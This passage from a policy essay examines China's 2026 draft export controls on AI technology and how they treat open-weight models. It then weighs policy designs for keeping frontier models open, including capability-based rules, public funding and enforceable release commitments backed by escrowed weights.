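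The draft would ban some exports, including AI technology for generating malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Other technologies, such as AI-assisted searches for software flaws, would be restricted and need a licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report how the commerce ministry would treat models that contain restricted technology.

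| Way of supplying the model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
| As a light version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installed locally for a foreign customer | Export, under the ordinary licensing rules |
| By publishing it as open source | Export, with an automatic and almost immediate licence |

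Technology that is already public would be outside the controls. The draft therefore favours openness in one way, since publishing a restricted model to the whole world would need less approval than installing it for a single foreign bank. But officials could later make the automatic licence harder to get. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but has chosen not to. It is also unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that can write malicious code.

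The public could comment until 15 November, and as far as public reports show, the ministries had announced no final version by early December. One part, set out in MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), took effect at once and requires companies to register before selling the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for foreign use. The form has fields for the recipient and the country, which suits a sale better than a public download.

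Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the proposal appeared. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model the day after the comment period ended, but no public evidence connects the two events.

### Do governments follow standing too?

A government might favour openness while its developers are behind and turn against it as they catch up. Some of the Chinese evidence fits this pattern, since the July talks and the October draft both came as Chinese models got close to the best American ones. Analysts told Global Times that China needs to update its controls because it now exports technology as well as importing it. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced (ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)), so which technologies are controlled depends partly on China's relative position.

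Other evidence suggests that the draft may not be a response to Chinese developers' competitive standing. China has revised its export control list regularly since 2001, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), and the same draft covers biomedicine and solar power. The ministry says it is concerned about malicious code, which would worry a government however its developers ranked. Most importantly, the draft makes open-sourcing easier than some other exports. China has prepared to control its best models but does not yet oppose publishing them.

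Whether US policy on open models has tracked the country's competitive standing depends on how standing is measured. American developers had the best models throughout, so their overall standing cannot explain why the government began promoting open models in 2025. But Chinese open models had overtaken American ones by then, and the government acted much as the hypothesis predicts companies will when they fall behind. The presidency had also changed hands that January, though, and the previous administration had decided in July 2024 to monitor open weights instead of restricting them.

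American politicians also seem to care more about whose models are open than about openness itself. Cotton wanted to keep government contractors away from Chinese open models, and the House committees want an American alternative. The idea that governments' positions on openness follow competitive standing is plausible but largely untested, because the evidence covers only two governments and there is at least one other good explanation for each.

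### What lasts after a developer closes

There are good reasons to rely on openness. Published weights do not disappear, and some licences are permanent. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable rights to people who keep to its terms. Custom licences can give users less protection, but they still bind the developer too. Staff and habits can also help openness last. DeepSeek has published every flagship model since 2023, and a company that hires researchers who want their work to be public may find it hard to stop publishing.

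A published model nevertheless loses value quickly. Suppose a hospital adopts an open model four months behind the frontier, and nobody publishes a better one. Two years later, the model is 28 months behind. It may still summarise letters well, but it will be a poor defence against attackers who have newer models. Many Llama users moved to other open models in much less than two years.

Subsidies can fail more badly than exemptions for single models. A developer that is behind could accept public computing time, use it to improve its methods, and then keep the resulting stronger model closed. The public would then have to buy a product it had helped fund. Exemptions for single models avoid this problem because a closed successor doesn't qualify.

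A plan that depends on any developer publishing good models is safer than one that depends on a particular developer. But one decision by the Chinese government could affect Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, so they should not be counted as four independent suppliers. For most purposes, a government should treat a release as permanent, but should not rely on the developer's policy to predict more than about one further release.

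### Policies that depend less on promises

Governments can reduce their dependence on a developer's intentions in at least three ways.

| Design | What it relies on | What happens if a developer closes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules triggered by each model's capability | Good tests before release | The next model simply falls under different duties | Does not ensure that anyone publishes |
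| Publicly funded open models | Continued public money | The public model remains available | Usually far behind the frontier |
| Binding release commitments | A contract the government can enforce | The developer pays or hands over the weights | May force out a dangerous model |

Rules based on a model's capabilities suit safety best because they do not depend on who made the model or why. However, the trigger for such rules is hard to choose. The EU counts the operations used in training, which are easy to measure, but a small, well-trained model can be more dangerous than a large one. Qiu and colleagues note that regulators must also choose between one overall score and separate scores for each field. An overall score could miss a model that is mediocre in general but excellent at hacking.

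The threshold at which a rule applies can also change when other companies release models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each new best open model would have raised the threshold for controlling closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

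The duties a law imposes on developers matter as much as the conditions that trigger them. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to certify their safety and keep monitoring them. Nobel and colleagues argue that no open-weight model could have met those requirements, because developers cannot patch or monitor other people's copies. Such a law would have prevented the open release of the most capable models without explicitly banning it, and a legislature that wants that result should decide on it openly.

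Public funding gives a government a model that nobody will close for commercial reasons. Apertus shows that this can work, but such models trail far behind the leading ones, and the sums involved help to explain why. Nobel and colleagues cite a Forbes report from February 2025 that put the EU's investment in open-source AI at $56 million. Four months later, Meta spent about 250 times as much on its stake in Scale AI alone. A public model can meet needs that companies neglect, but unless governments spend far more, it cannot replace Kimi K3 for a business that needs near-frontier performance. Public funding may not last either, since a new government can end the programme.

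Binding commitments address the problem directly. In return for money or computing time, a developer would agree in writing to publish the resulting weights by a set date. The dispute between Musk and OpenAI over what its founders had promised shows why the terms need to be precise.

Requiring repayment may not be enough to make a developer keep its promise to publish a model. Suppose a government provides $50 million of computing time and can demand repayment if the developer keeps the model closed. The developer will publish if closing the model would bring in only an extra $20 million, but if the model turns out so well that closing it is worth $300 million, the developer will repay the government and close it. The contract would fail in the case that mattered most, much as the fixed penalty does in the theory by Qiu and colleagues.

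A stronger contract would have the developer deposit the weights with a third party, which would publish them on the agreed date. The contract would need a safety exception, because nobody knows at signing how dangerous the finished model will be, and no one can undo the release. If the developer decides when the exception applies, it can use safety as an excuse to protect its income, so an outside body should decide after testing the model without the safeguards that apply only when the developer hosts it.

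Governments can demand such terms only from developers that want something from them. The US government could attach them to computing time for American start-ups, and the EU could attach them to grants for European ones. Neither has comparable leverage over Moonshot, whose models are the strongest currently available for anyone to download.
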